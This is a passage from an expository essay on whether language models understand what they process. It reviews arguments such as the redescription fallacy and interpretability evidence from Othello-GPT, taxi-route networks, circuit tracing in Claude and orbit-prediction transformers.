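Many sceptical arguments from the training task have a similar gap. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Buckner introduced the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers pretrain language models to reduce errors in next-token prediction, the models only predict tokens and so can't have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. They called the fallacy a symptom of a wider habit of answering questions about neural networks by theory alone, with sweeping claims that no experiment could refute.

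They find two mistakes in the inference that a model trained to predict text does nothing more than predict text. It ignores post-training, in which developers optimise a model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, which would be a mistake even for a base model. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with evolution. Its objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but it led to animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

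In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly explains the confusion using the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr thought we should describe any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. "It predicts the next token" describes only the problem. Kelly compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved one valley and not another.

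Kelly thinks compression preserves patterns that recur across many texts but loses the connection between a particular claim and the evidence for it, so Kelly doesn't conclude that models know things as people do. A model could learn what a well-supported sentence looks like, footnote included, without retaining which document supported it. Better prediction might then make footnotes more convincing without making them more accurate. An assistant can avoid some of this problem by finding and reading the document before answering, but that relies on search rather than on anything it learned in pretraining.

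The redescription fallacy also covers fewer arguments than it may seem to. Bender and Koller's octopus argument is about information missing from the training data, so pointing out that an objective is not a full description doesn't answer it. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that some limits follow from a model's design. For example, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provably can't solve certain problems unless developers change the network or how they run it.

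Refuting a bad argument against understanding does not provide a good argument for it. Hinton's remark, if read as a proof, relies on much the same unsupported inference as the sceptics' argument, from what training rewards to what the trained network must contain. We can only find out what a network contains by studying it.

### Different modes of understanding

Both sides have so far argued as if models either understand or don't, which Keller and Eisenmann consider a misconception. They say it lets critics treat any task that people can do and models can't as proof that models lack the ability altogether. Even among people, abilities such as keeping track of what others believe vary a good deal.

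Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. They say the human kind depends on concepts, which are mental models of things and what causes what. These models have few parts, and people can build them from little data. They illustrate how such understanding grows with the progression from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. Ptolemy's system wrongly placed the Earth at the center, but it predicted the positions of the planets well enough for astronomers to use it for more than a thousand years. Newton's law explained far more phenomena with far fewer assumptions, and it gave a cause for the planets' motion.

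A language model, by contrast, can store an enormous number of correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer take seriously both the possibility that it is a category error to talk of understanding here and the possibility that models form something like human concepts. They also ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations on this scale "spurious", or their results "shortcuts", if they could do everything that human understanding does, or things it can't do. Their more unusual suggestion is that we might call this a new, nonhuman form of understanding, and they mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as another possible case.

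They expected each kind of understanding to suit different problems. Large statistical models would do best on tasks that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on tasks where knowledge is limited but the causes are clear. That division looks less secure now that models have solved open problems in mathematics, although those models had kinds of post-training that were barely used in 2022.

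The bigger problem is that we could end up crediting any system that works with "a new mode of understanding". Mitchell and Krakauer don't give a test that distinguishes a new kind of understanding from a very large collection of heuristics, and they say scientists need better methods for examining how models work.

Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often do understand, in the internal-model sense, but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. The symbols in the internal model don't correspond neatly to the system it represents. The model doesn't explicitly reduce that system to simpler principles and does little to unify different cases.

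### Three varieties, and the evidence for each

Beckmann and Queloz give the fullest account of what researchers would have to find to show that a model understands. They define understanding something as grasping how its parts or instances are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of connection. Their evidence is mostly about features (patterns in a network's activations that correspond to some property of the input) and circuits (parts of the network that work together on one computation).

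| Variety of understanding | What the model connects | What researchers should find inside |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things, joined into facts that may change | Links between features that supply the facts, or a record of the current situation that researchers can edit to change the output |
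| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that carries out the rule and works on unseen cases |

The best-known example of a conceptual feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general might have done the same, so the researchers checked that only this bridge produced its strongest responses. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

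Beckmann and Queloz accept that any network that compresses text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the text. Finding such a correlation is therefore unsurprising, and it takes an intervention to show that the network uses the quantity.

Their main example of state-of-the-world understanding is a small network that kept track of a board game from a list of moves, and their main example of principled understanding is the network that learned to add by rotation. They don't count every general mechanism as principled. Many language models have a circuit that completes repeated sequences, so that if "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, a second "Michael" makes "Jordan" more likely. The circuit is general enough to work even on random tokens, but they say it doesn't connect any facts.

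If understanding means having an internal model, the framework replaces one vague question with several that experiments can answer. It doesn't settle whether understanding requires contact with the world.

### Shallow and deep mechanisms in one model

A model that has a good mechanism for a task may also use others. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, because training puts little pressure on it to use only one method per task, and several often run at the same time.

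Addition in Claude 3.5 is a simple case. When the model adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at roughly 92 and others work out the last digit. Together they give 95. This differs from the way addition is usually taught, but it isn't memorisation either. It seems closer to Freeborn's fractured understanding than to either extreme.

In other cases, a model's mechanisms interfere with each other. Researchers who studied syllogisms found a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, whatever the argument was about. But other mechanisms responded to whether the statements sounded plausible, and these could outweigh the logical circuit. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. People also tend to reject valid arguments with absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz think people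 can notice this habit and override it, whereas a model has little central control over which mechanism determines its answer.

In a more general test, Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated the weights that matter across many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made models much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about a passage they were given. In the models tested, storing particular cases and applying general methods therefore seem to depend partly on different weights.

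If this picture is right, "does the model understand?" has no single answer, even for one model and one definition of understanding. The answer depends on which mechanisms produced a particular output, and we can't identify those mechanisms from good results alone.

### Where the views make different predictions

No experiment bears on Searle's Chinese Room argument, but the other positions lead us to expect different results. In the table, "patterns only" means that models interpolate between familiar cases, and "understanding" means the strong reading of Sutskever's and Hinton's claims.

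| | Patterns only | Understanding | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside | Associations, with no rule or situation that the output depends on | A model of the subject that the network uses whatever the wording | Rules and world models for some tasks, alongside heuristics for the same tasks |
| What carries over to new tasks | Little, unless the new task resembles the training data | Most of what follows from the rule, and more as prediction improves | Whatever depends on a general mechanism, so results differ between similar-looking tasks |
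| How failures are patterned | They follow rarity and changes of wording | They come mainly from long or difficult problems, and become rarer as loss falls | Some occur when a heuristic outweighs a correct mechanism |

The strong view is compatible with models making silly mistakes. In 2023 Sutskever told Huang that networks already had many abilities but were "not quite very reliable", and called this the biggest obstacle to their usefulness. He expected further research to make them more reliable.

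Suppose someone asks a model which day of the week 11 September 2031 falls on, without giving it tools or space to write out its working. The answer is Thursday, but the model might well say "Tuesday", because much text connects 11 September with the Tuesday of the 2001 attacks.

That answer alone would not show whether the model has a working calendar rule. If the model has only associations, weakening the one between the date and Tuesday should produce some other guess. If it also has a calendar rule that the association overrode, the same intervention should produce "Thursday", and it should produce the correct day for other famous dates as well. On the strong view, a model that predicts text very well should seldom make this mistake. Two models could get the same share of dates right and still respond quite differently to this intervention.

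## What is found inside trained models

Checking whether a network has a model of its subject is easiest when we know exactly what that model should contain. A board game has a definite position after every move, and a city has a definite street map, so much of the most detailed evidence comes from small networks trained on games and routes. Like base models, these networks learn by next-token prediction, but their tokens are moves or turns rather than pieces of words.

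### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so you can't immediately tell from a list of past moves which moves are legal now.

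In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

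They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes for an untrained network of the same design got about 26% wrong, which suggests that the probes weren't just computing the board from traces of the moves.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They then checked its predicted moves against the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its predictions without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that can't arise in a legal game, so the network can't have been recalling moves from similar positions.

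*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a much simpler way to read the board from the network's activations. Li and colleagues had needed fairly powerful probes because they were looking for black and white discs, whereas the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got more than 99% of squares right. Adding a single vector to the activations flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later tested seven language models trained on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

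The strongest doubt about these results concerns how the network computes the state of the board. In 2024, researchers found a neuron that follows a narrow rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network then have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general rule.

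Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short if-then rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that pattern made legal. For most squares, that probability fell to under 1% of its usual value in 7.7% of cases, ten times as often as when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the network does use these rules, but it must also have other ways of finding legal moves, because in most cases the probability did not fall that far.

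Othello-GPT computes the board with heuristics, but the result is still a world model because it represents the state of the game and the network's predictions depend on it. The heuristics are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has found the compact rule that Beckmann and Queloz would call principled understanding. The network may use heuristics partly because of its design. A person can update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do that for a whole game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

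From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of the model than the complete board. They suspect the model uses a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use the board as well as the shortcut.

Even this well-studied network makes more mistakes than its top-ranked moves suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) found that the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on its activations could also distinguish legal from illegal moves, but the researchers haven't tested whether the network uses that information.

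### The taxi model that seemed to have no map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They used the start and end points of real taxi trips to generate routes over a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and then the moves, such as "N", "NE" and "E". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

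For all three networks, nearly 100% of top-ranked turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of routes between new pairs of places were valid from start to finish. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argued that checking whether a model's individual moves are legal is too easy a test. They imagined a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves more than 99% of the time because the columns are hardly ever full. For any two different positions, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not the other, but that sequence may be very long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

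The "compression" test compares longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, using an algorithm that added a false street only when no real one could account for a move. The map still had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. To test whether a network with a good map could produce these faults through occasional errors, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and got a map much closer to the real one.

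Detours caused more serious failures. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's choices with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of its choices reduced the share to 6%. The random-walk network did far better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its choices. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

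Large language models showed similar problems. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported that they could read the taxi's location from the random-walk network's activations. They computed a feature for each intersection by averaging the activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracting the average over all intersections. On new trips, they located the taxi by finding the feature that best matched the network's activations. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

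The researchers tested whether the network used these features by "teleporting" the taxi. For example, if the taxi is at an intersection one move south of its destination, the correct move is north. They subtracted that intersection's feature and added the feature of another, such as the one just east of the destination. If the network uses the features to decide where the taxi is, it should now choose west. In 200 such cases, it chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections.

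A map also has to show how the intersections are connected. The researchers inserted one intersection's feature, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test on ordinary trips, linear probes were right 89.2% of the time about which intersection a given move would lead to, even for intersections left out of the probes' training.

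Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, a circular pattern in the activations that represents the direction of the destination. When they fixed it to point in a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi headed that way with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of the moves were still legal. The intersection features therefore mainly determine which moves are legal, while the compass helps to choose among them.

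### How a model with a map gets lost

The network's routes implied a much worse map than the one found inside it. Beckmann and colleagues attribute this to superposition, a way for a network to represent more features than it has room to keep separate.

A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations. This network has 1,600 activations at each point in its calculation, so at most 1,600 directions can all be at right angles to one another. It needs directions for more than 4,500 intersections as well as everything else it represents, so the directions overlap. Among the intersection features, 244 dimensions capture 90% of the variation, and the angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees.

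Overlapping features partly activate one another. If the network represents the correct intersection with strength w, a feature at an angle θ to it gets a strength of w cos θ, even though the taxi isn't there. The wrong feature becomes the stronger one if random activity, or noise, favours it by more than

w − w cos θ = w(1 − cos θ)

For an angle of 48 degrees, cos θ is about 0.67, so this margin is about a third of w. In the mildest failures, the correct signal had a median strength of 360, which gives a margin of about 119. In the worst failures, its median strength was 171, which gives a margin of only about 56, and the noise was often strong enough for an almost unrelated intersection to score higher than the correct one.

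The signal weakens most in situations that were rare in the network's training. The training trips typically started about nine moves from their destination, but the trips used to draw the map started about 32 moves away. Situations in which a taxi has already made 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination make up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. Of the trips that broke the map's rules, 57% did so in these situations.

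The arrangement of the features limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and for 91% of intersections the feature was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections with similar features, it represents the taxi in the wrong place but will probably still choose a legal move. It also computes the taxi's position from earlier positions, so it often recovers. In the difficult trips, it represented the correct intersection again within five moves after 68% of errors.

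The taxi network groups situations by what can happen next, and it also has an accurate map. This grouping may be an early step in learning the map, although it might look like a sign of shallow learning, and Vafa and others viewed it critically in a 2025 study of Othello and planetary orbits. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training. At an early stage, they could read the complete set of legal moves from 87% of its intersection features, but could reliably locate only 9% of intersections. The network seems to have learned to recognize the kind of intersection the taxi was at before it learned to identify the exact intersection.

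### What the repairs show

If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal or reducing the noise should prevent illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues tried both when the network was about to make an illegal move. Where a similar but wrong intersection had taken over, reducing the noise cut the probability the network gave to illegal moves by 80%, and strengthening the signal cut it by 56%. In the worst cases, the reductions were 63% and 75%. The same repairs also worked on trips with forced detours, where random edits of the same size cut the probability by at most 9%.

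They then added the correct intersection's feature after every move. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. When three quarters of moves were open to forced detours, the share of trips that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

They also found that a low compression score does not necessarily mean the network has failed to recognise that two routes lead to the same place. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the network correctly identified the intersection where both routes ended. The score depended on the rest of the trip. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, it fell from 0.98 to 0.17, because the continuations took the taxi into the situations where the network gets lost.

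For these repairs, the researchers gave the network the taxi's true position. The repairs therefore show that the network can use its map when given that position, but not that it could find the position by itself. Even with this help, more than a quarter of the trips with forced detours failed.

The good map also exists only in networks trained on random walks. The first three rows of the table below are results from Vafa and colleagues, and the other three are from Beckmann and colleagues.

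| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, three quarters of moves forced | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Intersections located with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersections read correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
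| Median error when steered by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis holds up well for the two networks trained on shortest routes, which have a working sense of direction but no good map. For the random-walk network, the diagnosis was wrong if it was about what the network contains. That network did fail on detours and produce a strange map, but this was because it lost track of the taxi's position. Bad behaviour alone couldn't distinguish a network without a map from one that has a map but often misplaces the taxi on it.

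Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered a world model only if it can generate all the valid sequences and no invalid ones. The random-walk network fails that test regardless of what is inside it. The test is sensible for someone who needs directions, but less useful for deciding whether next-token prediction can produce an internal model.

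The taxi network also makes interpolation and understanding harder to tell apart. It has a map, and its moves depend on that map, but it fails mainly in situations that were rare in training, as people who think models only interpolate would expect. This pattern of failure therefore isn't enough to show that a model has only associations.

The training data seems to matter most. A network trained only on shortest routes can predict them well without learning much about the streets those routes avoid, while random walks cover far more of the possible routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games passed their tests, but one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board.

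The training objective also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token prediction does not particularly encourage a transformer to summarise the past, because the transformer can always look back at earlier tokens. They added a second training task, which requires the network's next internal state to be predictable from its current state and the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, one with this extra task and one without. Probes identified the next intersection correctly 94.8% of the time in the network with the extra task and 81.9% of the time in the other.

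### What probes cannot show

The Othello and taxi networks both show why a successful probe isn't enough to establish what a network has learned or uses. Beckmann and colleagues could predict an intersection's latitude and longitude almost perfectly from its feature, but they didn't show that the network uses these coordinates. The same method recovered about half the variation in latitude from an untrained network, so some of the apparent geography doesn't come from training.

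A probe can also make a poor model look good. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes, even though that network handled detours badly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes may wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. The most accurate probe is not always the best guide to what the network uses. In the shortest-route network, directions from a trained probe located the taxi with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for directions from simple averages. But when the researchers used these directions to teleport the taxi, those from the probe worked in 20.5% of cases and those from the averages in 35.5%.

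A failed probe also proves little. Linear probes for black and white got more than 20% of Othello squares wrong, although the model did represent the board, in terms of "mine" and "yours". Researchers can only probe for things they have thought of, in the form they have chosen.

Interventions are better evidence that a network uses a piece of information, but they can also fail to detect information it has. As the smaller taxi network trained further, its score on the test that inserts an intersection and a move fell from 59% to 32%, while probes showed its knowledge of the streets improving. Beckmann and colleagues think the network had come to rely more on a trip's earlier positions, which the test leaves out. They therefore treat success on the test as evidence that a network represents the streets, but don't count failure as evidence against it.

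### Tracing circuits in Claude

Large language models are much harder to study this way because there is no single correct map to compare with their activations. Researchers have still found features in them that represent much more than particular words, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic researchers went on to study how such features work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach particular answers. They used a method called circuit tracing, in which they trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from features that are easier to interpret, and used it to work out which features activated which others for a given prompt. Because the substitute might work differently from Claude, they then changed the corresponding features in Claude itself to see whether its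 output changed as predicted.

Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both mechanisms contributed to the original answer.

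The researchers also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So although a model outputs one token at a time, it can choose a word well in advance and build the line towards it, instead of finding a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

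When Claude adds 36 and 59, separate paths estimate the total and work out the last digit. One feature on the last-digit path responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Researchers also found this feature active in text that never mentions a sum, such as when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation, which is good evidence that the method is reusable.

When asked how it had got 95, however, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to do addition by whatever method improved its predictions. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore give a correct way to solve the problem while misdescribing the method the model used.

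Circuit tracing gave researchers a satisfying explanation of Claude's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover only part of what happens in the network. Each explanation also covers a single prompt, so finding that Claude planned a rhyme in one poem doesn't show how often it plans.

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), argues that the representations a model can put into words form a global workspace. In theories of the human mind, this term means a shared store of information that many specialised processes can use. If language models have something similar, Beckmann and Queloz may have underestimated how much central control these models have over their many mechanisms.

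## Whether what models learn carries over to new tasks

A network can use its internal picture of a board or a city to choose the next move and still gain little from it on other tasks. Newton's law of gravity is more useful than a table of planetary positions because it also explains the tides and the path of a thrown stone. If a model learns something like such a law from next-token prediction, it should need few examples to learn related tasks. It should also correctly infer facts that follow from its training data but don't appear there.

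### Testing a model by what it learns next

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the Manhattan taxi study, introduces the inductive bias probe, a test of how a model learns related tasks. It tests which rules a model favours when a few examples fit many different ones, without reading the network's activations as an ordinary probe does. A model that has learned how a domain works should favour rules that depend on the domain's true state, such as the position of the discs on a board.

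For a board game, the researchers carry out the test as follows:

1. They give each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further, on 100 labelled games.
3. They record the labels it predicts for other games.
4. They repeat this 100 times with new random labels and compare the predictions.

The labels mean nothing, so the test doesn't count right answers. It checks whether the model treats two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and tells them apart when they don't. The two scores are:

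R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

In an invented example, a piece starts on square 1 of a line of five squares, and each move takes it one square right (R) or left (L). We label square 2 with 0 and square 3 with 1, show three learners one example of each, and test them on all four inputs below.

| Moves so far | Square | Label shown | Learner that goes by the square | Learner that goes by the last move | Learner that goes by the legal next moves |
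|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, R, L | 2 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R | 3 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R, R, R, L | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The piece can move either way from both squares, so a learner that looks only at the legal moves can't tell the squares apart and gives one answer for everything. There are four ways to label two squares with 0 or 1, and averaging over all of them gives these scores:

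| Learner goes by | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 1 | 0.5 |
| The last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The legal next moves | 1 | 0 |

The learner that bases its answers on the square can't score more than 0.5 on D-IB, because two different squares get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect. They need both scores because a learner that always gives the same answer, as in the last row, gets a perfect R-IB.

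### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues used planets as their main test because astronomers once went from predicting orbits accurately with Kepler's ellipses to explaining them with Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

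It predicted orbits extremely well. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In one version of the probe, the researchers used numerical labels computed from these quantities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

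They also tested the network on force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed.

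They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they instead gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure produced Newton's law for all five samples.

The network had a fair chance, even though a planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. The fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, and the masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out how force varies with distance.

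The five formulas are better taken as evidence that the network's predictions follow no stable law. They don't show that it contains five laws of gravity, because a formula-fitting program will find a different accidental pattern in each sample if the predictions are erratic.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. Any of these models could have written out Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

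### What the Othello networks carried over

The same study tested five kinds of network on Othello. After training on game records, each network's top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB on the probe. A transformer that had not been trained on games before fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score.

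Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, as the third learner in the example does. To test this, they compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that didn't. D-IB was lower for the pairs with the same legal moves in all five kinds of network. For the transformer, it was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for the rest. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

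This is a reasonable thing for a network to learn when its only task is to predict the next move. The network may still represent the board, since the taxi network grouped intersections by their legal moves and also had an accurate map. In the same study, a good deal of knowledge about the board carried over to a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to identify whether black or white had more discs, the one trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training.

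The probe tests whether the board is the first thing a model relies on when it has only 100 arbitrary labels to learn from. This is a severe test, because a model can fail it even if it has learned enough about the board to learn useful tasks much faster. Still, the scores seem to measure something useful, since networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better when they learned new tasks about the board.

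### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, published in February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned the planets' positions into tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. A network starts with a random vector for each token, so at first it treats bins 3,500 and 3,501 as no more alike than bins 3,500 and 12, and it has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

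Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned to represent planets' positions. The best linear probe for a planet's coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

They measured how the problem grows by training small networks on waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the learned map was roughly

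1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network continued from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With that change, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

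The network still didn't learn Newton's law. When it could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and direction of the orbit's ellipse from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it could see only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

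The physics suggests why two positions make the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r follows

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The last two positions supply everything in this equation except a, the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only those two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve without computing any force.

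The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better over long horizons. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a method that computes each step from the last two positions. Better prediction therefore doesn't always bring deeper understanding. A developer who picked the network with the lowest long-range error would pick the Keplerian one over the Newtonian one. The ellipse fails only if something else acts on the planet, such as a second large planet nearby, and the training data contained no such cases.

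The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent forces, and that a network without Newton's law may still have a real model of orbits. It doesn't show that the representation of forces would carry over to new tasks. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not fine-tune the two-position network as the inductive bias probe requires. Their problem was also easier, with one planet and a sun of constant mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. And they chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know.

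### Facts that follow from other facts

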